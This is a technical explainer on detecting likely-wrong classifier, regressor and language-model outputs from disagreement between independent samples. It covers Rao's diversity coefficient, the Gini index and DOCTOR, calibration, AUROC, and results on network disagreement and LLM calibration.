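# Disagreement between independent draws as a sign of unreliable model outputs

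## What the detector has to do

A machine-learning model usually reports a single output for each input, but the model itself or a second model can provide a probability distribution over possible outputs. Some error-detection methods draw two or more samples from this distribution and treat a large difference between them as a sign that the output is unreliable. These methods apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, to regressors, which predict numbers, and to language models.

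In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday three separate times. The prompt requested a day and month only if the model knew them. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, because Kalai, the paper's first author, was born in autumn. A reader would have had no reason to doubt the first date on its own, but could tell from all three, without looking anything up, that at least two were false.

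The detector receives a trained model and an input, and must flag the model's output when it is likely to be wrong, without access to the true answer. Piantanida (2024), in the lecture slides *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction Diversity*, shows a detector that takes the model's probabilities and a threshold γ and returns 0 for "accept" or 1 for "reject". It computes a score s(x) for each input x and rejects when s(x) exceeds γ. Disagreement between samples is one possible score. A simpler option is to use the probability that the classifier gives to its top category, with a low value treated as a sign of a likely error.

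An input is bad if the model's output for it is wrong, and good otherwise. That definition is enough for a classifier, but a regressor almost never predicts the true number exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance ε. In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) count a prediction as good when an error measure d, such as the absolute difference between the true value and the prediction, is at most ε. On a wine dataset they used, a tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations made 87% of the test inputs bad on average, and a tolerance of 0.5 made 47% bad. Each tolerance therefore sets a different detection problem, and a result for one is weak evidence about another.

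The same input can also turn out well on one occasion and badly on the next, because the true value itself may vary. What an ideal detector would threshold is the probability of a bad outcome at x. In the notation of Altieri and colleagues it raises a flag when

P( d(Y, f(x)) > ε | x ) > γ,

where Y is the true value and f(x) the prediction. Nobody knows this probability in practice, so every usable score is a stand-in for it. If the probability happens to be the same for all inputs, there is nothing to detect, and no score will separate good inputs from bad.

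### What counts as a draw

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for one input. A draw is one output sampled at random from that distribution, or from a distribution supplied by an estimator fitted alongside the model. Two draws are independent if the first does not influence the second.

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer". It reports "cat" on every run, but a label drawn at random from those probabilities would be "dog" three times in ten. Multiplying the known probabilities gives the chance of any pair of independent draws, so no sampling is needed.

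A regressor returns the same number each time it is run on the same input, so the draws have to come from a second estimator, fitted to show how the true values scatter at similar inputs. One simple choice is a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on the input. Suppose a regressor prices a house at 300,000, and the estimator gives a mean of 305,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. Two draws might be 290,000 and 330,000, which lie 10,000 and 30,000 from the prediction. With a tolerance of 25,000, the prediction is within bounds for the first draw but not for the second. Altieri and colleagues also try a variant, the estimated error distribution, which is fitted directly to the size of the error instead of to the prices.

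With a language model, a draw is a complete answer, sampled word by word. There are far too many possible answers to list, so the detector has to sample them, and each draw requires another run of the model. The sampling must also be random, because a system that always chooses the likeliest next word will tend to repeat the same answer, whatever its probabilities are. Each run must also start afresh. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, recount a dialogue in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. These changes suggest the answers are unreliable, but the replies are not independent draws, because ChatGPT generated each one with the earlier ones in its context.

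Disagreement between repeated draws is easily confused with disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. Rudner and Toner describe an ensemble's usual measure of uncertainty as the standard deviation of its members' predictions. Suppose ten such models forecast whether a fair die will show a six, and all have learned the right probability, one in six. The standard deviation is zero, yet two draws from any one model differ 28% of the time. If the ten models instead classify a strange image and each is certain of a different category, two draws from any one model always agree, although the models disagree with one another. Using an ensemble requires training several models, and it measures how much the answer depends on which model came out of training. Repeated draws need only one model, but they can reveal only the uncertainty in that model's own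 probabilities.

Dropout, when used to estimate uncertainty, switches off a random part of the network on each run. Each run therefore uses a slightly different model, so dropout belongs with ensembles here. Rephrasing a question or adding noise to an image changes the input, so the outputs come from different distributions. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier work that detects false answers through inconsistency across related questions. Such methods may work well, but their results can't be assumed to hold for repeated draws on a single input without a separate test.

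### Noise, ignorance and calibration

Draws can differ for two reasons. Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from variation in the data that more training examples won't remove. The scatter of a die is one example, and Piantanida gives noisy sensors and human behaviour as others. Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned but could learn from more data. The scatter in DeepSeek-V3's dates comes from model ignorance, because the birthday has a single correct answer.

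In a small example from Altieri and colleagues, the true value is φ(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ²(x), and the regressor's prediction f(x) misses φ(x) by b(x). The signed error then has mean b(x), which is a fault of the fitted model, and variance σ²(x), which is data noise. The difference between two draws of the true value depends only on σ, so a regressor could be badly wrong at an input where the draws hardly disagree. Altieri and colleagues instead compare the draws' distances from the prediction. These distances do depend on b, provided that the estimator has captured it.

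A classifier's predictive distribution does not show how much of its spread is due to noise and how much to ignorance. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, accept this and design their score to measure the total. That seems right for flagging unreliable outputs, since the output is likely to be wrong in either case.

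Whether the spread means anything depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Rudner and Toner use a system that reads eye scans for signs of retinal disease: among the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should in fact show disease, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, for a yes-or-no outcome y and any stated probability α,

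P( y = 1 | stated probability = α ) = α.

Using disagreement between draws to estimate the chance of error also assumes that the model is calibrated. But calibration alone does not make a good detector. If one patient in ten has the disease, a system that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which patients are more likely to have it. A model that is calibrated in the laboratory also may not stay calibrated after deployment, when the inputs may differ from the training data.

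### Hits and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold γ raises both. The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (with ties counting half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

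*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a detector whose score is the chance that two draws from a classifier's probabilities name different categories. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier was right 95% of the time and the detector reached an AUROC of 94%. To catch 95% of the errors, the detector had to reject 17.9% of the correct predictions. Out of 10,000 images, that means it would flag about 475 errors and 1,700 correct predictions, and miss 25 errors. Roughly one flag in five points to a real error. The detector is still useful, since only about three in a thousand unflagged predictions are wrong, compared with fifty in a thousand without it. But if a person will check the flags, it is worth calculating beforehand how many of them will be correct predictions.

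Papers differ on which class they call positive, and the difference is easy to miss because the headline figure often has the same name.

| Source | Positive class | Rate held fixed | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granese and colleagues | wrong predictions | 95% of wrong predictions rejected | share of correct predictions rejected |
| Altieri and colleagues | bad inputs | 90% of bad inputs flagged | share of good inputs flagged |
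| Dadalto and colleagues | correct predictions | 95% of correct predictions accepted | share of wrong predictions accepted |

Two similar figures for DOCTOR on CIFAR-10 measure different things. Granese and colleagues report that, with a small adjustment to the input image, DOCTOR throws away 13.9% of correct predictions. Piantanida's slides include a results table from the work of Dadalto and colleagues, in which DOCTOR, with a different network and at a different point on the curve, lets through 14.3% of errors. The similarity between the figures is therefore not evidence of a successful replication. Swapping the two classes leaves the AUROC unchanged if the score also changes sign, but it changes figures reported at a fixed rate.

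The sign of the score also needs care. Dadalto and colleagues give a rule that declares an error when the score is at or below the threshold, but their training objective pushes the scores of errors up. One of Piantanida's slides uses the same formula to mark correct predictions instead, which fits the objective. A builder can quickly check the direction by running the detector on a few known errors.

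### After a flag

The simplest response is to abstain, or give no answer. This practice is known as selective prediction, and Granese and colleagues describe its aim as lowering the error rate while keeping as many correct predictions as possible. Whether abstaining helps depends on how mistakes are scored. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that most language model benchmarks take no points off for wrong answers, so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise similar one that abstains when uncertain. A builder who adds a detector and measures plain accuracy, counting abstentions as failures, should expect the detector to look harmful.

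The system can also pass a flagged case to a person. Rudner and Toner imagine an autonomous vehicle that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle, and a doctor who orders different tests for a patient with a 30% chance of disease than for one with a 0.1% chance, although the system would classify neither scan as diseased. Alternatively, a flag can trigger a slower method, such as a larger model or a search of reliable records. A search can resolve doubt about a fact such as a birthday, but not about the outcome of a die that nobody has thrown, for which the system should report the probability.

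To measure disagreement, the builder first picks a comparison function h, which takes two draws and returns a non-negative number that does not depend on their order. The builder then averages h over pairs of independent draws; the statistician C. R. Rao introduced this average in 1982 as a diversity coefficient. The next step is to check the premises that link disagreement to error, because they do not hold everywhere. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, ten independent trials all returned 2 or 3. The correct count is one, so even if all ten had agreed on either answer, they would have been wrong. If the premises hold well enough, the builder can replace a fixed h with one learned from a tuning set, a batch of labelled examples kept apart from training and testing. The builder also uses the tuning set to choose the threshold, and then has to test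 the finished detector on inputs that played no part in any of these choices.

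## Measuring how much the draws disagree

Anthropologists, geneticists and ecologists often need one number for how varied a population is and another for how far apart two populations are. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, the technical report behind the 1982 article that later papers cite, derived both from a function that measures the difference between two individuals. The diversity of a population is the average difference between two individuals picked from it at random. In error detection, the population is the range of outputs a model might give for one input, and the individuals are draws:

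H = E[ h(V₁, V₂) ],

where V₁ and V₂ are independent draws from the same distribution and h is the comparison function. If the possible outputs form a finite list with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average is a sum over all ordered pairs:

H = Σᵢ Σⱼ h(i, j) pᵢ pⱼ.

Rao chooses h independently of the probabilities, so that the same h applies to every population. h must be non-negative and symmetric, but it need not obey the other rules of a geometric distance. Dadalto and colleagues also set h(v, v) to zero, which makes H zero when the model puts all its probability on one output. Altieri and colleagues leave this condition out of their definition for regressors, so h can be large for two draws that agree with each other but both show a big error.

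Suppose a classifier sorts scans into benign, malignant and inconclusive, and gives one scan probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The simplest disagreement score h is 1 when two draws differ and 0 when they match. A graded h might still be 1 when one draw is benign and the other malignant, but only 0.2 when exactly one is inconclusive, because a repeat scan would settle the diagnosis.

| Categories drawn, in either order | Chance | Equality h | Graded h |
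|---|---|---|---|
| benign and malignant | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| benign and inconclusive | 0.14 | 1 | 0.2 |
| malignant and inconclusive | 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 |
| the same category twice | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (H)** | | **0.46** | **0.316** |

To compare two populations, Rao averages the difference over pairs with one individual from each, then subtracts the mean of the two populations' own diversities. The remainder is the extra difference that comes from belonging to different populations. When several populations are pooled, the total diversity is the average diversity within them plus the diversity between them.

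This split quantifies the earlier distinction between repeated draws and ensembles. With the equality h, the pooled diversity is 0.9 for the ten models that are each certain of a different category, all of it between the models, and 0.28 for the ten models that agree about the die, all of it within the individual models.

The between part is never negative if H is concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions is at least as diverse as the two are on average. H is concave with the equality h, but not with the graded h in the table. With the graded h, an even split between benign and malignant has H = 0.5, and a distribution that always gives "inconclusive" has H = 0. Mixing the two in equal parts gives 0.225, which is below their average of 0.25. This doesn't affect a detector that scores one input at a time, but it would make the between-model and within-model parts hard to interpret.

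### The Gini index and DOCTOR

With the equality h, only pairs of different categories count. All ordered pairs together have probability 1, and pairs of the same category have probability Σpᵢ², so

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

This is the Gini index, which Corrado Gini introduced in 1912. Ecologists call it Simpson's index, although *Measurement of Diversity* (Simpson, 1949) used the sum of squares itself, which is the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same group. With C categories that chance lies between 1/C and 1, so the Gini index can reach 0.5 with two categories and 0.9 with ten. A threshold chosen for one task may make no sense for a task with a different number of categories.

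DOCTOR uses the Gini index as its stand-in for the true probability of error. Writing g for Σpᵢ², Granese and colleagues reject a prediction when

1 − g > γ · g,

that is, when the chance that two draws differ, divided by the chance that they agree, exceeds γ. For the scan above the ratio is 0.46/0.54, or about 0.85. The ratio rises whenever the Gini index rises, so both put inputs in the same order, and γ = 1 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.5.

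Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, a guide to software for building decision trees, give another interpretation of the Gini index. If an object's true class follows the probabilities p, and someone labels the object at random using the same probabilities, the index is the chance that the label is wrong. A classifier is wrong less often because it always reports the most probable category. If the scan's probabilities are right, reporting "benign" is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 46% for random labeling.

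Granese and colleagues prove how far apart the two numbers can be. If Pe is the true probability of error, then

(1 − √g) − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ (1 − g) + Δ,

where Δ = 2√(2·KL), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. When the model's probabilities are exactly right, Δ is zero. The scan's chance of error must then lie between 0.265 and 0.46, as 0.3 does. The reason is simple in this case: the top probability is never smaller than the sum of squares and never larger than its square root.

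The guarantee weakens quickly as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. If the true probabilities for the scan are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is only about 0.03, but Δ is 0.48 and the bounds run from below zero to 0.94. The result explains why the Gini index is a reasonable score, but it barely constrains the error rate on a particular input unless the model's probabilities are very accurate.

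It is also unclear whether the Gini index detects errors better than the top probability alone. With two categories it cannot, because the index is 2p(1 − p), which ranks inputs in the same order as the top probability. With more categories, the two rankings can differ. When Granese and colleagues compared the two scores without adjusting the inputs, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on four image datasets. On three text datasets, the Gini index's AUROC was 0.7 to 2.3 points higher. They attribute such gains to the index using all the probabilities instead of only the largest.

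Their own results table casts doubt on that explanation. It includes a second version of DOCTOR, which divides one minus the top probability by the top probability. This ratio orders inputs exactly as the top probability does, so the two should have equal AUROCs. On CIFAR-10, however, the ratio has an AUROC of 68.5% and the top probability has 93.8%. On the text datasets, the ratio has the same AUROC as the Gini index, so the Gini index's lead there can't come from the other probabilities. Granese and colleagues mention that the range of thresholds tried can affect the results, which may explain these discrepancies. A builder who already uses the top probability should not expect much from switching to the Gini index.

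### Variance and Shannon entropy

For numbers, a natural h is the squared difference. Because the draws are independent and have the same mean,

E[(V₁ − V₂)²] = E[V₁²] + E[V₂²] − 2 E[V₁] E[V₂] = 2 var(V).

So this version of Rao's coefficient is twice the variance. For the house price in the previous section, with a standard deviation of 20,000, H is 800 million, in squared units of currency. Its square root, about 28,300, is easier to interpret, as a typical gap between two draws.

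Shannon entropy is the more familiar measure of spread. It is the average "surprise" of an outcome, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the outcome's probability:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy formula uses only the probabilities. If a house is equally likely to be worth 300,000 or 301,000, the entropy is one bit, and it stays at one bit if the second price is 600,000. With the absolute difference as h, Rao's coefficient is 500 in the first case and 150,000 in the second. Rao describes an entropy as a function of the whole distribution, in effect an index of how close it is to uniform, whereas his coefficient starts from a judgement about pairs of individuals.

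The Gini index doesn't account for distance either. Dadalto and colleagues point out that shuffling the category labels changes neither it nor entropy. But the two measures treat rare outcomes differently. Suppose one classifier splits its probability evenly between two categories, and another gives 0.75 to its top category and 0.025 to each of ten others. The second prediction is more uncertain by entropy (1.64 bits versus 1 bit), but less uncertain by the Gini index (0.43 versus 0.5). If the probabilities are right, the first prediction is wrong half the time and the second a quarter of the time, so the Gini index gives the better ranking here.

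In ecology, Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* has since combined the two approaches in a single formula, which accounts for differences between species and includes Shannon's, Simpson's and Rao's measures as special cases. A builder who prefers entropy can therefore still use distances.

### Estimating the coefficient from a few draws

When a detector has only N sampled answers, as with a language model, the standard estimate of H averages h over every pair of them:

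Ĥ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ h(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j.

Each pair consists of two independent draws, so its expected difference is H, and the average over all pairs has the same expected value. A draw appears in many pairs, which affects the variance of the estimate but not its mean. In 1949, Simpson gave the version that compares draws for equality.

Suppose ten draws produce one answer seven times, a second answer twice and a third once. Ten draws make 45 pairs, of which 7×2 + 7×1 + 2×1 = 23 differ, so the estimate is 23/45, or 0.511. Treating the frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as probabilities and computing the Gini index gives a lower figure, 0.46, because it averages over all 100 ordered pairs, including the ten that pair a draw with itself and so can never differ. With N draws, the Gini index is on average (N − 1)/N of the true value, which is half of it with two draws and 90%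 with ten. Multiplying by N/(N − 1) removes the bias. The sample variance divides by N − 1 for the same reason.

The shortcut gives too low a value on average, though the example doesn't show this. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true coefficient is 0.46, and the shortcut gives the same value in the example because the ten draws match those probabilities exactly. Most samples of ten will not, and the average of the shortcut over all possible samples is 0.414.

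The bias doesn't change the ranking if every input gets the same number of draws and h is zero for identical draws, because every score shrinks by the same factor. If some requests time out, or the system samples more answers for some questions than others, the scores are no longer comparable. An input with five draws loses 20% of its score on average, while an input with twenty draws loses only 5%.

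Scatter is the larger problem. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Two draws differ with probability 0.18, but ten draws all agree 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. The estimate is then zero, as it would be for a model that is completely certain. It takes 29 draws to bring the chance of unanimous agreement below 5%. Simpson also worked out the variance of the estimate, which for large N is roughly

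(4/N) · [ Σ pᵢ³ − (Σ pᵢ²)² ].

For this model and ten draws, his exact formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.15, nearly as large as the 0.18 being estimated. With forty draws, the standard deviation falls to about 0.08.

How much accuracy a detector loses by estimating the coefficient from a few draws depends on how different the good and bad inputs are. In an idealised case, the model's most likely answer has probability 0.9 on every bad input and 0.99 on every good one, with a single alternative each time. The exact coefficient would separate the two groups perfectly, but estimates from two draws reach an AUROC of only 0.58, ten draws reach 0.79, and thirty draws reach 0.95. A weak result with a small sample may therefore come from the sample size rather than the idea behind the score. If the model's probabilities are available, using them avoids this loss.

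Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten draws and 190 for twenty. That is trivial when h checks whether two labels match, but not when each comparison calls another model. Averaging over pairs that share no draws, such as the first with the second and the third with the fourth, is also unbiased and needs only N/2 comparisons, but the estimate will usually vary more.

### Choosing a fixed comparison function

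The choice of h should depend on what counts as a bad output. If all wrong categories are equally bad, equality is the natural choice, and a graded h may make the detector worse. For example, a classifier that splits its probability evenly between two similar dog breeds is wrong half the time, but an h that treats the breeds as nearly the same would give that input a low score. Equality doesn't work for continuous outputs, because two draws almost never coincide and every input would score close to 1. Freely worded answers have a similar problem, so a detector for them has to compare meanings.

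If some confusions are worse than others, h can be the loss from confusing two outputs. Therneau and Atkinson describe this as a generalised Gini index, in which L(i, j) is the loss from assigning class j to an object of class i. Their software uses another method. Their objections to the index include that it may not be concave and, more seriously in their view, that it uses only the average of L(i, j) and L(j, i). If missing a tumour has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the index gives both mistakes a loss of 5.5. With only two classes, the losses multiply every score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

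When the direction of a mistake matters, it is better to compute the expected cost of the output that the model actually reports:

Σᵢ pᵢ L(i, f(x)).

With those losses and a 20% chance of a tumour, the expected loss is 2 for reporting "no tumour" and 0.8 for reporting "tumour". Disagreement between draws is the same in both cases, because H depends on the model's probabilities and not on which output it reports.

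For numerical outputs, h should be some kind of distance between draws. The squared difference gives great weight to rare outliers. If nine draws are 12 and the tenth is 1,200, the score is enormous, even though 36 of the 45 pairs agree exactly. The absolute difference is less extreme. If h is 1 when two draws differ by more than a set tolerance and 0 otherwise, these ten draws score 0.2 however far away the outlier is. Altieri and colleagues require h to be bounded, which rules out the squared difference unless it is capped. A gap of 10,000 in predicted price also matters more for a cheap house than for an expensive one, and dividing by the prediction is one way to adjust for this.

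When an output has several parts, h can count the parts on which two draws differ, much as Rao counts the positions at which two individuals carry different gene variants. If a model extracts five fields from an invoice, the coefficient then splits into one term per field, so a builder can see which fields the draws disagree on. Alternatively, h can be 1 if any field differs and 0 otherwise. When each field differs in 10% of pairs, independently of the others, the first version averages 0.5 and the second averages 0.41. The second version suits a system that cannot use a record with even one mistake.

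Two draws of a regressor's error can be close together even when the prediction is badly wrong. Suppose the estimated error distribution at some input is concentrated tightly around 50,000. The two draws will be nearly identical, so any h based only on the gap between them gives a score close to zero. To avoid this, h has to depend on the size of the two errors as well as the difference between them, and a builder can learn such a function from labelled examples.

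## When disagreement tracks error

Two premises connect disagreement between draws to error. The first is that the true answer Y at a given input has the same distribution as the model's draws. For example, if the model labels a scan "benign" with probability 0.7, the scan is benign with probability 0.7. The second is that Y is independent of the draws once the input is fixed.

Let V₁ and V₂ be two independent draws, and let pᵢ be the probability of answer i. Then

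P(V₁ ≠ V₂) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ), because V₂ differs from i with probability 1 − pᵢ, and

P(V₁ ≠ Y) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ), because under the two premises Y does too.

So the chance that two draws differ equals the chance that one draw is wrong. By the same reasoning, the average of any comparison function h over two draws equals its average over a draw and the true answer.

The second premise usually holds, because the random numbers used in sampling don't depend on the correct answer. It can fail if annotators see the model's answer before they decide on the correct one. They will tend to favor that answer, and the measured error will then be lower than the disagreement.

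The first premise is much harder to satisfy. A person has only one birthday, so no distribution spread over several dates can match the truth for that question. But the argument still works for a calibrated model if the premise is applied to a group of inputs. Suppose the group is all the scans to which a classifier gives probabilities of 0.7 for benign, 0.2 for malignant and 0.1 for inconclusive, and each scan has one correct category. If the classifier is calibrated, those categories make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the group. A random draw is wrong 30% of the time on the benign scans, 80% on the malignant ones and 90% on the inconclusive ones. The average error rate is therefore 46%, which is exactly how often two draws for the same scan differ, although no individual scan has that error rate.

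### From a random draw to the reported answer

Most classifiers report their most probable answer instead of a random one. Let m be the probability of that answer and H the Gini index, the chance that two draws differ. No pᵢ exceeds m, so Σpᵢ² is at most m. It is also at least m², because m² is one of its terms. Therefore

1 − m ≤ H ≤ 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m).

If the premises hold, the reported answer is wrong with probability 1 − m, which lies between H/2 and H. When two draws differ 10% of the time, the reported answer is wrong between 5% and 10% of the time. These bounds are a slightly looser version of those that Granese and colleagues proved for DOCTOR, with their correction for inaccurate probabilities set to zero.

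If the model splits its probability evenly among several answers, H equals the error rate, which is the low end of the range. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, H is 0.0198, which is near the high end, at almost twice the error rate of 0.01.

### Confident and wrong

Now suppose the model gives those same probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, but the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Two draws still differ only about 2% of the time, but the reported answer is wrong 80% of the time. The bounds above would put its error rate between 1% and 2%.

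Writing qᵢ for the true probabilities, the gap between error and disagreement is

P(V₁ ≠ Y) − P(V₁ ≠ V₂) = Σ pᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ).

The gap is positive, as in this example (0.77), when the model gives too much probability to the answers it favours, and negative when it gives them too little. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers whose true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, its draws differ 48% of the time, although its reported answer is wrong only 5% of the time. A detector would then flag many correct outputs.

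In regression, disagreement can also fail to track error because the reported prediction comes from one model and the draws from another. Suppose that the second model has learned the distribution of the true values perfectly, that this distribution is normal, and that an error of more than 1 counts as bad. If the prediction is unbiased and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction is bad about 4.6% of the time. If the prediction is biased by 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, it is almost always bad. Yet the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two draws is 0.71 in the first case and only 0.14 in the second.

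The bias adds to the error but not to the gap between draws, so more draws or a better estimator will not reveal it.

### Ranking inputs and estimating their risk

A detector can work well even if its scores are inaccurate as probabilities. Suppose draws disagree 2%, 10% and 30% of the time on three kinds of input, and the model's error rates on them are 10%, 25% and 50%. The disagreement rates understate the risk of error on all three kinds but rank them correctly, so a developer can measure the error rates on a tuning set and choose a threshold accordingly.

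Uneven miscalibration does more damage. If half of 1,000 inputs have a score of 0.02 and an error rate of 2%, and the other half have a score of 0.3 and an error rate of 30%, the AUROC is 0.76. Adding 100 inputs on which the model is confident but usually wrong, with a score of 0.02 and an error rate of 80%, lowers the AUROC to 0.61. Any threshold low enough to catch the new errors also flags all 1,100 inputs.

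Some uses require a calibrated probability of error, not just a ranking of answers by how likely they are to be wrong. A developer may want to tell users that an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, have the model abstain when the expected loss from answering is too high, or estimate the model's accuracy on unlabelled data. Recalibrating a model can correct its stated probabilities, but does not necessarily improve the ranking.

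### Disagreement between separately trained networks

The best-known theorem about disagreement deals with estimating accuracy without labels. It concerns two networks of the same design, trained separately for the same task. If each is wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, they could disagree on any fraction of them from 0 to 2ε. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that the disagreement rate is in practice close to ε when the networks learn from different training sets. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that this remains roughly true when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples.

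The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images. The figures are averages over 100 networks.

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
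| order of the data only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by considering all the networks that the training procedure could produce. They treat the share of these networks that would answer "cat" for a given image as the probability of "cat". Comparing the answers of two trained networks is then the same as comparing two independent draws from these probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected disagreement equals the expected test error, by the same argument as before.

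They also prove that the gap between the two can't exceed the calibration error in the last column. To compute that error, they compare each probability q with how often the categories that received it were correct, then add up the differences, weighted by how often q occurs. The bound is about three to four times the actual gap, but the gap and the bound rise together.

The theorem holds on average, not for individual images. Nakkiran and Bansal had found that on many images the networks disagree more often than they are wrong, on many others they disagree less often, and the differences largely cancel out. This rules out one natural explanation for the match, that all networks get the easy images right and guess at random on the rest, because disagreement would then equal error on every image. Disagreement can therefore give a good estimate of accuracy over a whole dataset but still be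 poor at detecting individual errors.

Jiang and colleagues say that their result also covers two draws from the probabilities of a single calibrated network. A repeated-draw detector relies on this case, but their experiments don't test it. They also cite earlier findings that single networks tend to be overconfident, while ensembles tend to be well calibrated. The close match in the table is therefore weak evidence about draws from one network.

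Kirsch and Gal (2022) reduce the theorem to a few lines of probability in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate that the model's own probabilities imply, which they call its predicted error. The theorem assumes a kind of calibration that makes predicted and actual error equal almost by definition. This calibration also has to hold on the data in question, and checking it takes labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

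Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume on data that resemble the training set. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted the test images by disagreement and measured calibration as they added images with higher disagreement. Calibration got worse, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and on a set of paintings, cartoons and sketches.

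So the theorem's guarantee is weakest on the inputs that a detector is most likely to flag. However, test error in these experiments still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which Kirsch and Gal note calibration does not explain. This helps with ranking, because the order of the inputs can stay the same even when calibration is lost. The circularity is also less serious for a detector than for an estimate of accuracy, because a builder can label one tuning set and then use the detector on many unlabelled inputs, though the problem returns if those inputs differ from the tuning set.

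### Calibration in language models

Calibration for sampled text has to be measured on meanings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this kind of calibration on models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each question and used another language model to reduce each one to a short standard form. They took the share of answers with the most common form as the model's confidence.

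Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation and prove parts of it. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer on those questions. Training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. But the model produces one word at a time, so this adjustment requires it to estimate, before the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is hard if the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet done. Instruction training can also break the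 match between confidence and accuracy, because it no longer trains the model only to predict text.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across six models, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. The formatting that chat applications put around a user's message added another 2.7%. Most people use models in this form, so a builder can't assume that a chat model's disagreement rate equals its error rate, and the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

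*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a way to restore the link between disagreement and error through training. The model receives one reward for correct answers and a second that depends on whether agreement among its sampled answers matches their correctness. This method requires questions with known answers and control over the model's training, which someone adding a detector to a finished model may not have.

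### Training on pairs of true answers

Even perfect calibration doesn't show whether a model's draws vary because of noise in the data or because of the model's ignorance. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance for every scan in a large group that it can't distinguish. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over each one, or half the scans could clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model has not learned the difference.

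Two doctors labeling each scan independently can show whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. They will disagree on half the scans if the scans are ambiguous and on none if the scans are clear. One doctor's label per scan isn't enough, since half the labels will be "yes" in either case. The informative draws here are the doctors' labels, which come from the true distribution and not from the model.

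*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. The training data contain two independent true answers for each input. The model learns to predict the first from the input alone, and the second from the input and the first answer. If its prediction from the input alone already matches the true distribution of answers, seeing the first answer can't improve its prediction of the second. Otherwise the first answer is a clue, and a well-trained model will use it (the "cheating" in the title).

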